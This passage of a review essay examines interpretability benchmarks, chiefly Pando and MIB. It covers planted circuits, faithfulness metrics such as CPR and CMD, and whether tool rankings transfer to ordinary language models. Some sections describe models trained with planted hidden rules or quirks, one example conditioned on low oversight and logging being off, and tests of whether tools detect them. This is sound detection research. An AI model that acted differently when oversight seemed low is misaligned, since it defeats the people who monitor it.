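Success on planted circuits may also not carry over to circuits learned in training. Khan and colleagues tried three of the models on ten components of an addition circuit in Llama-3-8B. Claude described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 six, but Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the planted circuits, got only one right. It often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

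### Measuring what the internals add

If an agent can learn something from behaviour alone, the value of an interpretability tool is how much it improves on an agent with the same behavioural evidence. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) applies this comparison to tools that use one language model to describe another's activations in words. On a common set of tests, a baseline given only the input text did at least as well as these tools. The tools could therefore have passed by reconstructing the text from the activations, without revealing anything about how the model processed it.

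Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built the comparison into a benchmark, *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes or no according to hidden decision trees. Each tree uses between one and four of an input's ten fields. For example, a model might say yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Every agent sees the same ten inputs with the model's answers and has to predict its answers to 90 other inputs. Some agents also receive the output of one interpretability tool before predicting.

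Zhong and colleagues also trained some models to explain their true rule, some to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields, and some without any explanation. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool that examined its internals. When they were missing or false, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

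Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let I be the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's answer once the agent has the examples, the explanation and the new input. The best achievable accuracy rises by at most √(I/2). If I is zero, the tool cannot help, and if it is 0.005, the gain is at most five percentage points. A tool that does not raise an agent's accuracy in *Pando* may still help a better analyst, because the agent may have failed to use the information it received.

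The comparison also depends on how the testers trained the models. The 80 models that Wang and colleagues retrained came from *Pando*'s group without explanations. The released versions had lost about 14% of the original model's score for chat quality, and their written reasoning had become much less natural. In one example, a released model gave no reason when asked to explain its decision, so the agent investigating it did worse. Training that damages a model's ability to talk weakens the behavioural baseline, which can make internal tools look more valuable than they would be on an undamaged model.

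## MIB and the step from planted circuits to ordinary language models

Researchers test tools on planted circuits because they hope to use the tools on language models whose circuits nobody knows. This makes sense only if the tools that do best on planted circuits also tend to do best on ordinary models. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released by Aaron Mueller and colleagues in 2025, allows a small check of this because it covers one InterpBench network and four language models trained in the usual way.

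### Circuits and causal variables

MIB has two tracks, each with a public leaderboard. In the circuit track, a tool scores a network's components or connections by importance, and the highest-scoring ones form circuits of increasing size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the tasks and reports the results of a competition based on MIB.

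| Task | Example | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | completing a sentence with the right name | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | Llama-3.1 |
| Multiple choice | naming the color of a box that the question describes as brown | Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
| ARC Easy | simpler school science questions | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
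| ARC Challenge | harder school science questions | Llama-3.1 |

The models range from 117 million parameters (GPT-2 small) to 8 billion (Llama-3.1). MIB includes a model on a task only if it answers at least 75% of the questions correctly, since there is little point in looking for the circuit behind an ability the model lacks.

The causal variable track tests whether a tool can find where a model represents a quantity. When a model adds 27 and 64, for example, it might compute a carry of 1 from 7 + 4. The tool proposes a place in the activations and a way to read the carry there. The tester copies that value into a run on 12 + 13. If the tool has found a carry that the model uses, the answer should change from 25 to 35. The score is the share of examples in which the expected change occurs.

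For the carry in Llama-3.1, the best method scored 54% on average across layers and 65% in its best layer. The method may have missed part of the carry, or the model may often add without using one. Testing the method on a network with a planted carry could help distinguish between these explanations, but the published results in this track cover only ordinary models.

High scores are ambiguous too. One team added nonlinear functions to the strongest existing method, which looks for directions in the activations. This raised the score for finding the variable for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible tool may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. In the same results, features from sparse autoencoders scored lower on average than single neurons in all 12 comparisons, which fits the autoencoders' trouble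 with planted features.

### The area under the curve and the distance from 1

Both circuit scores for ordinary models use faithfulness, which MIB defines as

f = (m(C) − m(∅))/(m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is how strongly the model favors the correct answer over the answer for an altered prompt. N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit scores above 1 if its m is higher than the full network's, which can happen when it leaves out components that work against the correct answer.

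Plotting f against circuit size gives the faithfulness curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better. The table shows two made-up tools.

| Share of connections kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
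| Tool A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Tool B | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.175 | 0.825 |

Tool A matches the network with a quarter of its connections. Tool B needs half of them and then overshoots badly, but it scores better on CPR. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to look for circuits that perform a task well and CMD to explain what the model does, including its undesirable behaviour. CMD is clearly the better metric when the goal is to recover a mechanism.

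Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. MIB tests circuits containing 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the network. If the area is computed by joining these points with straight lines, the 50% circuit gets 40% of the weight. The four circuits with 1% of the network or less together get 1.4%, although they are the ones a person might be able to understand.

### One planted network

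The InterpBench network contains a planted IOI circuit, so MIB can compare a tool's scores with the true edges, using the area under the ROC curve. The next table shows this area alongside average results on ordinary models, calculated from the figures Arad and colleagues list for 11 combinations of model and task (counting addition and subtraction together). The versions of EAP differ in how they ablate, and the versions of EAP-IG differ in whether they average gradients between inputs or between activations.

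| Method | ROC area, planted | CMD, ordinary | CPR, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| EAP, averages | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| EAP, altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.07 | 1.56 |

The two orders are almost opposite. EAP-IG on inputs comes last on the planted circuit and first on ordinary models by both scores. The rank correlation between the planted order and the order by CMD is −0.8.

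This is much weaker evidence against transfer than it looks. With only four methods, a correlation of −0.8 or lower would arise by chance one time in six. The order by CMD also depends heavily on two poor results for EAP-IG on activations, both on the science questions with Llama-3.1. Without those results, that method would have the lowest average CMD. If we use only the four ordinary models' results on IOI, the task that the planted circuit performs, the correlation rises to 0.2.

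The planted test also uses a different score from the tests on ordinary models. It measures whether a tool finds the right edges, while they measure behaviour. These scores can disagree even on the same networks. On the planted networks that Tan and colleagues used, the ranking of five methods by ROC area had a correlation of only 0.5 with their ranking by behaviour. MIB would be more informative about transfer if it also reported CMD for the planted network.

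EAP with averages probably falls from second place to last because of a mismatch in ablation. It replaces signals with their averages when searching for a circuit, but MIB tests every circuit on ordinary models by replacing signals with those from altered prompts. The comparison with the planted edges involves no ablation, so the mismatch does not arise there. Seth and colleagues note in *CircuitKIT* (2026) that changing the ablation method alone can reverse a ranking of discovery methods.

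These results come from one planted network, so we can't tell how much the ROC areas would vary with another circuit or training seed. Gupta and colleagues found that EAP was clearly the worst of five methods on 16 planted networks, whereas on this network two versions of EAP beat one version of EAP-IG. The ranking of methods may therefore vary even among planted networks, before anyone tries to apply it to ordinary language models.

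### Leaderboard scores far above 1

The competition brought eight new methods for finding circuits, but none of the entries that Arad and colleagues list has a score on the planted network. One entry, which averaged the scores of four existing methods, reached a CPR of 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs. Both had a CMD of 0.03, and CMD is close to saturation on this task.

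These numbers cannot all describe the same circuits. A CPR of 1.85 implies a CMD of at least 0.85, because the area above the line at 1 counts towards the distance. The tools presumably chose connections by signed effect for one score and by absolute size for the other. A good CPR and a good CMD in the same leaderboard row therefore do not describe a single circuit.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that learns to rank a network's components by importance. At each training step, the tool picks a circuit size at random, replaces most of the signal from components outside the current top group of that size, and adjusts the ranking to strengthen the network's preference for the correct answer. It ranked first on MIB's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry.

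A perfect copy of the network would have a CPR of 1, so an average CPR of 5.6 means the circuits' average CMD is at least 4.6. The circuits therefore behave very differently from the models they came from. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR rewards overshoot and gives too much weight to large circuits. They propose another score, which counts how often the circuit prefers the correct answer and gives more weight to small circuits. Overshoot does not raise this score, but a circuit still gets no credit for reproducing the model's mistakes.

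In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared the leader's circuits with those from their own tool on MIB's 12 combinations of model and task. Most of the leader's advantage in CPR came from the part of the curve where faithfulness exceeded 1, and their tool was ahead on CMD. They had an interest in this result, and they ran their tool only once per combination. They also report that the leader's faithfulness rose somewhat faster at small circuit sizes, which contributed to its CPR lead.

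Other recent papers also focus on ordinary models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for Llama-3.1, and *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) reports CPR and CMD for four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Without a planted circuit, a study has to use performance as the standard. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared rankings of attention heads in GPT-2 and observed that "none of the five orderings is ground truth".

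### A minimum standard

People usually defend planted tests by arguing that they are easier than real ones. Zhong and colleagues write that success in *Pando*, which uses small models and explicitly labelled fields, does not guarantee success on harder problems. But they find the failures worrying because they expect real models to be at least as difficult. On this view, a planted test can rule out a tool but cannot show that it will work on real models.

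Keeping only the methods with a ROC area above 0.75 on MIB's planted network would have dropped the two with the lowest (best) average CMD on ordinary models and kept the one with the highest. A tool may fail because of a peculiarity of the planted network, such as InterpBench's small gradients, so it is safer to reject a tool that fails on several kinds of planted network than one that falls below a threshold on a single network.

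Backup components are also a reason to expect a tool that succeeds on planted circuits to fail elsewhere. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, a main group of heads copies the correct name, and backup heads take over when the main group is ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the main group had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When they held later components at their normal values to prevent compensation, the effect was 1.16 for the main group and 0.60 for the backups. Such backups would mislead a tool that ablates one component at a time, but InterpBench's models should have few of them because their training discourages them.

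Planted behaviours give a further reason for caution. Szablewski and colleagues ranked training methods by how easily tools could read the planted quirk, and found that the ranking often changed with the quirk or the base model. Reordering the training data made little difference, so these changes were probably not due to chance, although they checked this on only one quirk.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models to imitate the answers of the quirky ones. An interpretability tool that answers questions about activations identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases in the original models but only 16.3% in the imitators, even though the imitators showed the quirk about as often. They recommend including imitators in benchmarks as hard tests that are easy to make. These tests are not necessarily more realistic, since nobody knows how readable such a quirk would be if it had arisen by itself.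 But a tool that succeeds on both kinds of model at least doesn't depend on one way of planting the quirk.

### Can interpretability have a ground-truth benchmark?

Some researchers doubt that a benchmark can do for interpretability what ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did for image recognition. Researchers could test every program against ImageNet's known labels and quickly reject bad ideas, but no comparable score measures whether someone understands a network. The doubters cite an experiment that applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, a computer chip whose design is fully known. The methods produced plausible accounts that missed how the chip works.

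One of InterpBench's developers has replied that this is an argument for planted circuits. The chip experiment could expose the methods' failure only because people already knew how the chip worked. With planted circuits, testers would only need to make the networks realistic enough, rather than anticipate every way an explanation could go wrong.

The doubters reply that nobody can be sure a network trained realistically has learned the expected algorithm, while one forced to learn it may not resemble a network that learned freely. They still think planted tests are well worth building, but that researchers should keep up their other checks rather than simply pursue a higher score.

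The dilemma is a good reason not to treat a score on planted circuits as a measure of progress on ordinary models. It is a weaker objection to using planted circuits to expose errors, because a tool that reports a false edge is wrong about that network, however artificial the network is. MIB's leaderboard supports the warning about pursuing scores, since CPR rose far above the value a perfect copy would get. But this happened on ordinary models, where there was no known circuit that could have revealed the problem.

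Running a network already predicts its behaviour perfectly on any input someone has tried, so a more radical objection is that predictive accuracy is a poor goal for interpretability. Knowing the mechanism could still help with inputs nobody has tried, which is one reason to test recovery separately from fit.

### What would count as transfer

A convincing study would rank the same tools on many planted networks, from tiny ones to models with billions of parameters. The larger networks would gradually gain properties of ordinary models, such as backup components, multiple tasks, and features that share dimensions. If the ranking stayed the same as size and realism increased, we would have some reason to expect it to hold on an ordinary model. If it changed at every step, a tool's success on the small networks would be weak evidence that it works on ordinary models.

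Comparing more tools would make agreement between the rankings more meaningful. Four tools would rank in the same order on two networks by chance one time in 24, and six tools one time in 720. Researchers would also need to use the same scores throughout and fix their predictions for ordinary models before testing those models.

A test of whether method rankings carry over from planted circuits to ordinary models should not require more agreement than ordinary models show among themselves. Arad and colleagues report CPR on every combination of model and task for six older methods, including two that score whole components. On IOI, the ranking of methods on GPT-2 small correlates at 0.46 with the ranking on Qwen-2.5, 0.94 with Gemma-2 and 0.83 with Llama-3.1. Rankings can therefore carry over to a model about 70 times larger, as Llama-3.1 is. But the correlation between the rankings for IOI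 on GPT-2 small and multiple choice on Llama-3.1 is −0.14, so a planted IOI circuit may be a poor guide to other tasks.

Individual tools can be even less consistent. One competition entry, which scores whole paths through the network, had a CPR of 2.24 for IOI on GPT-2 small but only 0.35 on Qwen-2.5, not much above the roughly 0.25 for a random order.

Planted networks can also serve as controls within a study of an ordinary model. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, used them to check that their method could distinguish copying from recall. Such a control is most useful if the planted difference is about as large as the one being studied. Copying and recall differ greatly, but the researchers wanted to rule out subtle differences between rare and common words. They calculate that the smallest advantage their test had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending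 on the model. A planted network with a difference of that size would have directly tested whether the method could detect it.

Even a stable ranking could show only that tools which find planted edges also tend to produce faithful circuits in ordinary models, not that the models use those circuits, because the scores on ordinary models measure behaviour. Planting a circuit inside a large pretrained model would partly address this, since testers could then check the edges in a more realistic setting. They would still have to show that the extra training had not made the planted circuit easier to find than the model's own circuits.
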